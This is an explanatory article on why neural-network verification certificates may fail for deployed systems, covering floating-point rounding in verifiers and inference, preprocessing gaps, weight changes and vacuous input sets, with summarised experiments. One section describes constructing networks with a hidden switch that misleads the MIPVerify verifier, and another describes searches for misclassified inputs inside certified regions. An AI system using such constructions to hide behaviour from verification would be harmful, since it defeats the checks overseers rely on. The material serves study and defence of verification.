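# Why a neural-network verification result may not hold for the deployed system: floating-point arithmetic, preprocessing, weight changes and empty input sets

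## What a "verified" result says, and what must hold for it to cover a deployed network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that the tester tries. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025), the work began with networks that act as controllers in autonomous systems. It later spread to image classifiers, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can alter the class that a network assigns to an image.

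A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Its positive answer for one network, one input set and one property is called a certificate. The certificate describes a mathematical function, but the deployed system is a program that also involves a number format, a numerical library, a processor and code that prepares the input. Concluding from "verified" that "the deployed system is safe on these inputs" therefore requires further premises, each of which can fail.

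### The verification query

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden values:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network computes a score for each of two classes, a = h₁ + 0.75 for class A and b = h₂ for class B, and picks the class with the higher score. Suppose its owner wants it to pick class A whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The margin, a − b, must then be above zero for every such pair of inputs.

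Every verification query has the form "for all x in X, P(f(x))". Here f is the real-number model, which is the network computed in exact arithmetic, X is the input set (the square), and P is the property (a > b). This query is small enough to check by hand. The margin equals 2x₂ + 0.75 where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 0.75 elsewhere, so it is always at least 0.75 and the property holds.

Practical queries differ mainly in size. In a robustness query, X contains all images within some distance ε of a given image, and P requires that the predicted class stay the same. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, uses an aircraft collision-avoidance network that maps five measurements to one of five advisories. One of its properties, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers translate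 this property into intervals on the five measurements and a constraint on the output.

A verifier searches for a violation of the property, an x in X for which P(f(x)) is false, and the person who writes the query usually has to state the violation rather than the property. In the example, the query has five constraints that must hold together: x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 1 and a ≤ b. If some input meets all five, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. If none does, the query is unsatisfiable, which users read as "verified". The rules of the field's annual contest state this convention (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check because it is a claim about infinitely many points,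 and deciding whether a query is satisfiable is NP-complete even for simple networks.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness is what matters for safety, but neither is much use alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples for a minute and returns "true" if it finds none is complete, because there are none to find when the property holds, but its "true" proves nothing.

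### How verifiers reach an answer

*Bound propagation* pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2 and x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The worst combination gives a margin of 0 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so the method must return "unknown" even though the property holds. The bound is too loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, but h₁ is 0 only at the origin, where h₂ is also 0. Tighter variants such as DeepPoly and CROWN propagate linear expressions instead of plain ranges. If the bounds are still too loose, branch-and-bound splits the problem into pieces. In the example, splitting the square at x₁ = 0.5 completes the proof, because plain ranges then give a margin of at least 0.25 on each half. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound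 on graphics processors.

*Mixed-integer programming* turns the query into an optimisation problem. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign gets a variable d that is 0 or 1. For h₂ the constraints are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − d, h₂ ≤ d

The constraints force h₂ = x₁ − x₂ when d = 1 and h₂ = 0 when d = 0, so together they reproduce the ReLU exactly. h₁ needs no such variable, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative on the square. A solver then minimises the margin over both cases and finds 0.75. In exact arithmetic the method is sound and complete, though the number of cases can double with every undecided neuron. SMT solvers, which search over logical and arithmetic constraints together, perform a similar case analysis. Szász and colleagues caution that solvers this sophisticated may contain heuristics that break soundness.

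*Lipschitz-based certification* needs only one constant L per pair of classes, which bounds how much the margin can change per unit of distance in the input. If the margin at x is larger than L times ε, it stays positive everywhere within ε of x. In the example, the first layer stretches distances by at most √2, and so does the step from hidden values to margin, which gives L = 2. The margin at the centre of the square is 1.75, and the corners are about 0.71 away. Since 2 × 0.71 = 1.42 is less than 1.75, one multiplication and one comparison are enough to certify the square. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that such checks take milliseconds per input, which makes it practical to certify entire test sets. However, the stretching factors of large weight matrices can only be approximated, and a sound certifier must approximate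 them from above. A single constant for the whole network also usually overstates its sensitivity, so the method fails to certify many inputs that are robust.

### The files a verifier reads

A verifier typically takes two files, one for the query and one for the network, which comes in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that lets one tool read a network trained in another. An ONNX file contains a graph of operator calls (a matrix multiplication, a convolution, a ReLU), named tensors that hold the weights, typed inputs and outputs, the versions of the operator sets, and metadata. The ONNX specification is deliberately "runtime agnostic", meaning that an interpreter, a code generator or a piece of hardware may execute the graph. The file therefore does not fix the order in which a program adds the terms of a long sum. It also does not always fix the mathematics in detail. In September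 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found one sentence in the convolution operator's documentation describing what it computes.

The query comes in VNN-LIB. In the syntax of version 1.0, the five constraints of the example are these, with X for the inputs and Y for the scores a and b:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

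The format is simple, but specifications written in it can be long. By Cordeiro and colleagues' count, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in this format for a small image, and people are unlikely to proofread that many lines carefully.

Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), adds a version number and explicit declarations of the networks, with the shape and number type of each input and output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains two of the design choices. First, an author may declare a network's values as float32, say, or as "real". An author who chooses "real" explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a function over the real numbers, and acknowledges that the answer may not hold for the floating-point program. Version 1.0 could not express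 this difference. Second, a declaration names no particular ONNX file; the user supplies the file when starting the verifier, so people don't have to rewrite queries whenever they re-export a model. As a result, a query and the word "unsatisfiable" do not identify a network, and anyone who keeps a certificate also has to keep a record of the file.

### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most network weights and activations as floating-point numbers, each a whole number of limited length (the significand) times a power of two. The significand has 24 binary digits in float32 and 53 in float64. When the exact result of an operation does not fit the format, the processor rounds it, by default to the nearest number that does. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error from one such rounding. For a format with p binary digits in its significand, u is 2⁻ᵖ, or about 0.0005 for float16,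 6 × 10⁻⁸ for float32 and 10⁻¹⁶ for float64. If the result stays within the format's range, the computed value is the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is between −u and u, plus a tiny extra term for products very close to zero.

Individual errors of that size are harmless, but later operations can magnify them. Consider 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right. Just above 2²⁴, float32 can represent only every second whole number. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 falls midway between two representable numbers, the tie-breaking rule rounds it to 2²⁴, and the subtraction gives 0. Float64 can represent the intermediate value, so the result is 1. The float32 addition stayed within its permitted relative error, but the subtraction cancelled the large terms and left an error as large as the correct answer. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Floating-point addition, unlike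 addition of real numbers, is not associative, so two programs that implement the same formula can return different outputs.

### Five premises between a certificate and a deployed system

When a verifier returns "verified" for f, X and P, five things must be true for the property to hold for the deployed system.

1. The verifier is right about the real-number model: P(f(x)) really does hold for every x in X.
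2. The deployed arithmetic preserves the property, whatever rounding and order of operations the program uses.
3. The encoded function includes every step that acts on the input between the outside world and the network's first layer.
4. The deployed weights are the verified weights.
5. The input set is non-empty and contains the inputs that matter.

Even then, the result shows only that the network's outputs satisfy P. Cordeiro and colleagues use a separate proof step to establish whether P is enough to make the surrounding system safe.

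The small network shows how each premise can fail while the others hold. Most verifiers themselves compute in floating point. Without the constant 0.75, the smallest margin on the square would be exactly zero, at the origin, and the strict property a > b would be false. A verifier whose rounding raised its lower bound on the margin by a billionth would still return "verified".

Floating-point arithmetic can also make the deployed network behave differently from the verified one. With the 0.75 restored, suppose the program adds 2²⁴ to score a and then subtracts it again. Over the real numbers, the function is unchanged and the certificate is still correct. At x₁ = 0.125 and x₂ = 0, the exact scores are a = 0.875 and b = 0.125. In float32, however, 0.875 + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴, so the subtraction leaves a = 0 and the program picks class B at a point inside the certified square. The constant is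 contrived, but the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic is general. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number model, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce.

Preprocessing can also make the result fail to hold, even without rounding. The query covers only network inputs between 0 and 1. If the preprocessing code scales sensor readings to between −1 and 1, the network can receive x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for which a = 0.75 and b = 2. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between a requirement stated in the problem's units and one stated in the network's units. Steps such as normalising and resizing an image create this gap.

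Weights change when someone retrains or compresses a model. In the example, doubling the weight on h₂ makes b = 2 and a = 1.75 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and the certificate no longer covers the network in use. ONNX also permits a runtime to let its caller override a stored weight that shares its name with a graph input. One safeguard is to record a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, at verification time and compare it later. The manual for Vehicle, a specification language that generates queries for verifiers, describes such a check in *Verifying a specification*. It warns that the tool does not detect changes to the network file while verification is running.

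Errors in the input set are the hardest to notice. If someone swaps the bounds on x₁ when writing the query, the constraints require a number that is at least 1 and at most 0. No such number exists, so the query is unsatisfiable for every network and the result is vacuous. A non-empty set can still leave out inputs that the network will receive in use. There is usually no precise definition of those inputs, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that specifications commonly use small regions around the training examples instead. The verification result does not cover inputs outside those regions.

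These failures are of three kinds. If the verifier is wrong about f, its answer is false, and a better verifier or an independent check of its proof could expose the mistake. If the arithmetic, preprocessing or weights differ, the answer may be true, but it describes a different system from the one in use, and improving the verifier does not help. Szász and colleagues point out that verifying in full precision still verifies the theoretical model unless the deployed network also computes in full precision. A certificate over the wrong inputs belongs to this second kind, since it is true of inputs other than the ones of interest. If the input set is empty, the answer is true but covers no inputs. The proof is valid, no counterexample exists, and the result would be the same for a worse network.

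All but the first of these can occur with a flawless verifier. The literature calls a positive answer a false certificate if some input in the set violates the property in the execution that the certificate is taken to cover. These cases therefore still produce a false certificate whenever a user takes the answer to cover the running program and that program violates the property on such an input.

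## Rounding errors inside the verifier

The first premise is that the verifier is right about the real-number model. Verification algorithms usually come with a proof of soundness, but the proof assumes exact computation, and most verifiers use floating point because it is much faster. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation. A certificate from such a tool can be false even for the real-number model.

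### How rounding gets into a proof

Bound propagation is sound only if every computed range contains every value that can occur. Suppose a verifier works with three significant decimal digits and needs the range of x + y, where x lies between 1.23 and 4.56, and y lies between 0.0456 and 0.0734.

| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 1.2756 | 4.6334 |
| Each end rounded to nearest | 1.28 | 4.63 |
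| Each end rounded outward | 1.27 | 4.64 |

Here, rounding to nearest moves both ends of the computed range inward, so the range leaves out some sums that can occur. If the property is x + y ≥ 1.28, the verifier returns "verified", although x = 1.23 and y = 0.0456 violate it with a sum of 1.2756. Outward rounding moves the lower end down and the upper end up, so the range contains every possible sum and the verifier correctly does not certify the property. Outward rounding is also possible in binary floating point, because the IEEE 754 standard defines rounding down and rounding up as well as the default, rounding to nearest.

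An error in the last digit matters only when a property holds or fails by a very small margin. Mixing large and small numbers in one constraint can cause much larger errors, because the small number can be lost to rounding. In float32, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. In float64 the same loss begins at 2⁵³. Mixed-integer programming is prone to this problem because the constraints for an undecided ReLU use the bounds on its input as coefficients. In the small network above these coefficients were both 1, but in a deep network with loose bounds they can be many orders of magnitude larger than the weights.

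Because of rounding, a computed point rarely satisfies every equation exactly, so solvers also treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is smaller than a threshold called the feasibility tolerance. When a solver returns a counterexample, this tolerance usually does little harm, because the worst outcome is a false alarm, which the user can detect by running the network on that point.

Rounding errors are dangerous when the solver gives the opposite answer, that no solution exists. A solver can prove this for linear constraints by finding a weighted sum of them in which all the variables cancel, leaving a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. In floating-point arithmetic the variables cancel only approximately, and the solver treats small enough leftover coefficients as zero. If the sum is actually 10⁻⁹z ≥ 1, the solver may round it to 0 ≥ 1 and report a contradiction, but the sum does not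 rule out a solution if z can reach 10⁹. Such tolerances are therefore most dangerous in problems that also contain very large numbers.

### Networks built to mislead a solver

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that such errors can hide gross misbehaviour as well as change the result in borderline cases. They mainly targeted MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They built small networks in which one neuron adds two very large terms of opposite sign and one small term. In exact arithmetic, the large terms cancel, the small term remains, and the network changes its class on part of the input range. If the solver adds the small term to a large one first, the small term is lost to rounding and the whole range appears to belong to one class.

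The verifier can go wrong because rounding loses small addends and the verifier does not control the order of addition. Commercial solvers rearrange a problem using many heuristics, often proprietary, so a user cannot easily predict that order. The network and the verifier both used float64, but the network matches the real-number model when it adds the small term last, as its designers intended. In that case, the error is only in the verifier.

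The researchers ran MIPVerify on 8,500 settings of the network's parameters to check whether any valid input changes the class. They used two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, and the open-source GLPK. Such an input existed for every setting, but MIPVerify always reported that there was none, whichever solver it used. Weights that large would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so the researchers also spread them over 20 or 50 layers. MIPVerify was wrong about all of these networks too, except at the smallest magnitude they tried, where it was wrong with every solver for 92 to 99% of the networks.

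They then attached such a switch to an existing classifier for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A faint change to one corner pixel made the combined network shift its prediction to the next digit. The change was small enough to fall inside the input set around every test image, so the true error rate under attack was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

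Two ordinary attack programs, which search for counterexamples without proving anything, did better. One succeeded on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. But when the researchers made the switch respond to a pattern of several pixels, both programs' success rates fell below 3%, the same as on the original classifier. Testing can therefore catch a verifier's mistake, but it is a weak safeguard when someone is trying to hide the mistake.

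Zombori and colleagues also tried four other verifiers, in what they describe as preliminary measurements.

| Verifier | Small constructed network | MNIST classifier with the hidden switch |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct | Not tested |
| Neurify | Wrong for large input sets | "Safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Correct, but wrong after a small change to the network | "Safe" for 180 of 980 images, "unknown" for 800 |
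| RefinePoly | Not tested | "Safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided for the rest |

Every "safe" in the right-hand column is false. Neurify's result may come from a programming error, since its bounds included infinite and undefined values. RefinePoly combines a mixed-integer solver with DeepPoly. DeepPoly's developers claim it is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but the combination still gave a wrong result. ReluVal, the only tool to pass, widens its intervals by a fixed constant, and the researchers suspect that a network designed for that constant could make it fail too.

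The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. The two large terms then no longer cancel but leave a remainder on the order of ten million, which makes the small term negligible. Half the time the remainder is negative and the switch stays off permanently. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can now detect it. Among perturbed copies with a working switch, MIPVerify with Gurobi found the true behaviour of every small network and detected the switch in the MNIST classifier for 98.3% of the images. The perturbation did not change the original classifier's accuracy or its error rate under attack.

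Repeating the check on several perturbed copies makes detection more likely. An approving body could also approve the perturbed copy instead of the original, so that any switch the perturbation disabled stays disabled. However, perturbation defends against only one construction. It leaves the verifier's arithmetic as unreliable as before, and the researchers conjecture that other numerical attacks exist.

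### Certified radii that are slightly too large

False certificates do not require a specially built network. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked at certifiers that return a radius within which the prediction cannot change. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary:

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

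A program rounds the sum, the norm and the quotient, so the radius it computes can be slightly larger than the true radius R. An input whose distance from x lies between the two radii can then change the class, even though the certificate covers it. Standard attacks rarely find such inputs because the gap between the radii is so small. Jin and colleagues searched for them by moving from x straight towards the decision boundary until they reached the computed radius, then trying thousands of neighbouring floating-point vectors. In one MNIST example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the misclassified image lay at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924.

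Rounding also affects that distance, so they counted successes in two ways. The lenient count uses the distance as ordinary floating-point software computes it, while the strict count uses a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance. A sound certifier should score 0% on both.

| Certified classifier | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | levels off at about 50% | levels off at about 5% |
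| 45 linear classifiers, one per pair of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, certified by β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with only positive hidden weights, mixed-integer solver | 60.76% | not tested |
| Ordinarily trained network, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |

Each test on the neural networks started from an image that changed the class, and the verifier was asked to certify a radius equal to that image's distance from the original. β-CROWN, a bound-propagation method in α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 such radii. The plateau near 50% for random linear classifiers arose because the computed radius was too large about half the time, as expected if rounding goes up as often as down.

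The experiments show that an attacker can find inputs inside a certified radius, on ordinary images and models, at which the running classifier changes its answer. These rates do not measure how often a certificate was false for the real-number model. Many successes depended on rounding in the distance, as the sharp drop from the lenient to the strict count shows. Jin and colleagues also judged each change of class by running the classifier in floating point, so the rates include some effect of rounding in the classifier. The rate of up to 21.11% is for randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it and certifies a radius with high probability. That rate fell to 4.79% when the number of copies rose from 100 to 10,000, which suggests that sampling error contributed more than rounding.

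Subtracting a small safety constant from every radius would not solve the problem, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. For one contrived linear classifier, the error reached about 1,000. The formula above gives a radius of more than 10¹⁶ for that classifier, so the relative error was tiny, but any safety constant chosen for ordinary images would have been far too small.

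### Outward rounding

As a remedy, Jin and colleagues propose computing the allowance afresh each time with interval arithmetic. The certifier replaces each number with an interval and each operation with a version that rounds outward, then returns the lower end of the final interval for R. They prove that if a radius formula is sound in real arithmetic, this lower end is also sound. On the random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to 0% for every input size and on both counts. They did not test the remedy on neural networks.

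Murray describes rounded interval arithmetic as an established remedy and gives the verifier PyRAT as an example. It is slower because each operation must compute both a lower and an upper bound with controlled rounding. It is also less precise, since ranges widen as errors accumulate and the verifier returns "unknown" for some true properties. In float64, this widening is usually small compared with the looseness that bound propagation already introduces.

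The protection also has to cover every step. ReluVal propagates linear expressions between its intervals, and Zombori and colleagues point out that it computes the coefficients of those expressions in ordinary floating point. They therefore consider the published method not completely reliable, even though it withstood their attack.

### Exact arithmetic and a proof about the code

A certifier can avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction of two whole numbers of unlimited length. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for Lipschitz-based certification in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification.

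They verified the code as well as the arithmetic because an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues had three flaws. Only one came from rounding. For models with very small weights, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of zero, so any positive margin passed the check at any ε. The other two were ordinary bugs that interval arithmetic would not have prevented. One made the certifier report that 98.42% of MNIST test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58, and the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The other made it certify any output whose scores were all equal.

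The earlier certifier also had a design problem, because it could underestimate Lipschitz constants. These constants depend on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate this norm, repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a starting vector and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. No vector stretches by more than the norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a norm of 2, but successive estimates starting from (1, 1) are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. A certifier that stops at 1.96 would accept a margin of 1.98 at ε = 1, even though that margin is too small for the true constant of 2.

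*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that this underestimate inflates certified radii. It adds that LipNeXt, a recent training method, uses reduced precision for efficiency while maintaining its weight constraint, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It rests on two facts:

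‖MᵀM‖₂ = ‖M‖₂² and ‖M‖₂ ≤ ‖M‖_F

Here ‖M‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖M‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The method repeatedly replaces the matrix with its transpose times itself, takes the Frobenius norm of the result, and then takes one square root per iteration. For the example matrix, the bounds are 2.24 with no iterations, 2.03 after one and 2.001 after two, all above the true norm of 2.

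Exact fractions grow longer with each multiplication, so the program rescales each matrix, cuts its entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on what it cut off. It also computes square roots with a method whose result is never below the true root. The proof relies on a few standard facts about norms that the researchers assumed without proving in Dafny.

The exact method certifies almost as many inputs as the unverified certifier. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of the test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier. Once the norms are computed, each output takes about 8 milliseconds. The main drawbacks are that the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms and that computing tight norms is slow. It took 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and hours for CIFAR-10, a set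 of small colour photographs. Murray puts the time for the CIFAR-10 network's first layer alone at tens of hours.

### Float64 with tracked error

Murray removes most of that computing time by doing the slow multiplications in float64 and proving a bound on their rounding error. There are faster exact formulas for an upper bound, but on these networks they overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. These factors multiply across layers, and the resulting constant would be too large to certify anything.

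Each step of the method multiplies the transpose of the current matrix A by A. An entry of the product is a sum of p terms, and rounding changes it by at most γ times the product of the lengths of the two columns involved, plus a tiny allowance for results close to zero, where

γ = (1 + u)ᵖ − 1

For float64 and a sum of 3,072 terms, γ is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹³. Over the whole matrix, the error is at most γ‖A‖_F² plus the tiny allowance. The program divides the product by a scale factor c to prevent overflow, rounds the result back to float64 and measures the error of that rounding exactly. It adds the two errors, both measured after scaling, to give a total δ for the step. After the last step it takes an upper bound s on the norm of the final matrix and works backwards through the steps, each time replacing s with

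√(c · (s + δ)), rounded up

Every rounding error enlarges the bound, so the final value cannot fall below the true norm. Only the bookkeeping still uses exact fractions, and it involves far fewer operations than the multiplications.

Float64 alone cut the time for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to minutes. The first layer's weights form a 512 × 3,072 matrix M. Because M and its transpose have the same norm, the program can iterate on the 512 × 512 product MMᵀ rather than the 3,072 × 3,072 product MᵀM, which accounts for the rest of the reduction. Computing the norms for the whole network then took 19.5 seconds. On the three image models that Murray compared, the bounds agree with the exact-fraction results to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

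It does give less assurance about the code. Murray proved the algorithm correct in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that runs it is an unverified Python program, whereas Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier's code. In tests on the three image models, the real-arithmetic part of Murray's program exactly matched the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' certifier, but a proof would also cover untested models.

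If the verifier applies outward rounding, exact fractions or tracked error at every step, the first premise is true, meaning that a positive answer is correct for the real-number model. None of these methods yet covers the deployed program. Tobler and colleagues' theorem, for example, concerns a network that computes in real arithmetic. Zombori and colleagues warn that making the verifier more precise can even create a new mismatch, because a designer can build a network that depends on a rounding error that the deployed program makes and the more precise verifier does not.

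## Differences between deployed floating-point inference and the verified model

The second premise is that the deployed arithmetic preserves the property. This premise can fail even when the verifier is right about the real-number model, because the deployed program rounds the result of almost every operation. The program may also add the same numbers in a different order on another machine, or in another run on the same machine.

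### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues describe the deployed network as a function r that depends on its environment E as well as on the input. The environment includes everything that can affect the result, such as the number format, the rounding mode, the hardware, the libraries and the order of operations. If that order can vary from run to run, r(x, E) is the set of all outputs that have a non-zero probability. A verifier's "true" can then mean either of two things:

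- Theoretical: for all x in X, P(f(x)).
- Practical: for all x in X that the number format can represent, and all z in r(x, E), P(z).

A verifier is theoretically sound if the theoretical statement holds whenever it returns "true", and practically sound if the practical statement does.

A property can hold for the real-number model but not for the deployed floating-point program, or the other way around. If the model violates the property only at x = 1/3, the program may still satisfy it on all its inputs, because no binary floating-point format can represent 1/3. Conversely, the program can violate the property at an input where the model satisfies it. The weights can also differ if the deployment format cannot store them exactly.

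Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not close this gap, because it only removes errors from the proof of the theoretical statement, which does not include r. In the earlier example of a program that adds and then subtracts 2²⁴, an exact verifier would still certify the whole square. The exact result would carry over if the network also ran in exact arithmetic, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, knew of no deep learning library that offers this.

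### How much outputs vary between machines

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same trained image classifiers and inputs on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with CPUs only and 11 with GPUs. The same model and input produced up to 26 different output vectors. Each CPU gave the same result every time, but across all the CPUs there were 3 to 16 different results, depending on the model. On the GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs changed between runs on the same machine.

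CPUs give different results mainly because of SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A processor that adds four numbers at a time keeps four running totals and combines them at the end, while one that adds eight at a time keeps eight, so they group the same sum differently. The number of cores also matters, because adding cores leaves each one with less work, eventually too little to fill the widest instructions. Across nine Intel and AMD processor designs, Schlögl and colleagues counted five different results with 2 cores and three with 16.

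On GPUs, the main cause of these differences is the choice of convolution algorithm. Some algorithms turn the convolution into a matrix multiplication. Others, such as Winograd's, first transform the inputs and filters, which reduces the number of multiplications but adds rounding. Just before the first inference, the software times each candidate once on random data and uses the fastest, so the choice can depend on what else the machine is doing at the time. On one Nvidia P100, 33 runs with the same model and data used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different results.

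Even a simple calculation can give different results on two GPUs. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used a matrix multiplication to sum the squares of the entries in a 100 × 100 matrix, where every entry was 0.01. The exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905, an error 16 times as large.

A verifier also cannot assume that the deployed system follows the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic. Murray tested individual additions and multiplications in TensorFlow and found that it replaces float32 and float64 results extremely close to zero with zero. This departs from the IEEE 754 default, and TensorFlow has no supported way to turn it off.

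Schlögl and colleagues report that these differences rarely changed the predicted class, so test accuracy does not reveal them. Their conference slides give two examples with garment images. In one, two Intel processors gave "shirt" a confidence of 0.98742348 and an AMD processor gave it 0.98742346. In the other, the Intel processors chose "shirt" with 0.50000011 and the AMD processor chose "coat" with 0.49999996. Both numerical differences are tiny, but the second changed the label because the two classes were almost tied. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) likewise finds that in medical image models a numerical difference is harmless when the margin is large and becomes visible when it changes the leading class.

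According to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), the scores behind a language model's answer to even a short question can also differ between inference systems, although the answer itself usually looks the same. Programs also depart from their models for reasons other than rounding. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reported issues in which language-model inference software silently produced wrong, inconsistent or lower-quality output, and attributes about 19.4% of them to floating-point instability with no logical defect. The rest come from bugs in the framework, the model's implementation or the low-level computing routines, which a certificate for the real-number model does not cover either.

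### False certificates near the decision boundary

Jia and Rinard were the first to show systematically that such differences produce false certificates. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist adversarial attacks and did not alter the weights after training. They then compared the results of the verifier MIPVerify with the networks' outputs under five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. The input sets allowed each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by at most 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

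The search uses the irregularity of rounding. When the researchers changed a single pixel by less than a millionth, the network's scores jumped about unpredictably, although no ReLU had switched on or off. The jumps therefore came from rounding. If the true margin at some point is positive but smaller than these jumps, a few random changes nearby may be enough to make the computed margin negative. The search for such a point has three steps:

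1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify's answer is about to change. At the chosen brightness it still returns "robust", but at a brightness lower by less than 10⁻⁷ it does not.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the surrounding input set at which the margin is smallest.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image, keeping those that lower the margin in the PyTorch implementation under test, until the class changes or the search gives up.

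The researchers ran the search on 32 test images from each dataset, all of which MIPVerify had certified before they were darkened. The table shows how many of the 32 images the search succeeded on.

| Convolution implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
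| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of these, 32 involved Winograd convolution, which is faster but less accurate than the other methods. The search always succeeded when the starting margin in the tested implementation was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the largest starting margin it overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Many attempts failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before the search got close enough to the boundary, so a faster verifier might have led to more successes.

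These results show that an attacker who can choose the input needs no influence over the weights. They do not measure how often a certificate fails for an ordinary photograph, because the researchers chose the brightness of each image to make failure likely. Rounding in the distance calculation, which explained many of Jin and colleagues' successes, has almost no effect here because the researchers checked every distance in both float32 and float64. The experiment does not separate errors in the network's execution from errors in the verifier. MIPVerify computes in float64 with its own tolerances, so some of the 82 certificates may have been false for the real-number model too.

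CROWN, a verifier that computes looser bounds, was less prone to false certification. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. The looser bounds provided a safety margin, but only for networks with ordinary weights. When Jia and Rinard constructed a network whose two scores were never more than 10⁻⁷ apart on the input set, CROWN certified it, but the search found a violation in all five implementations.

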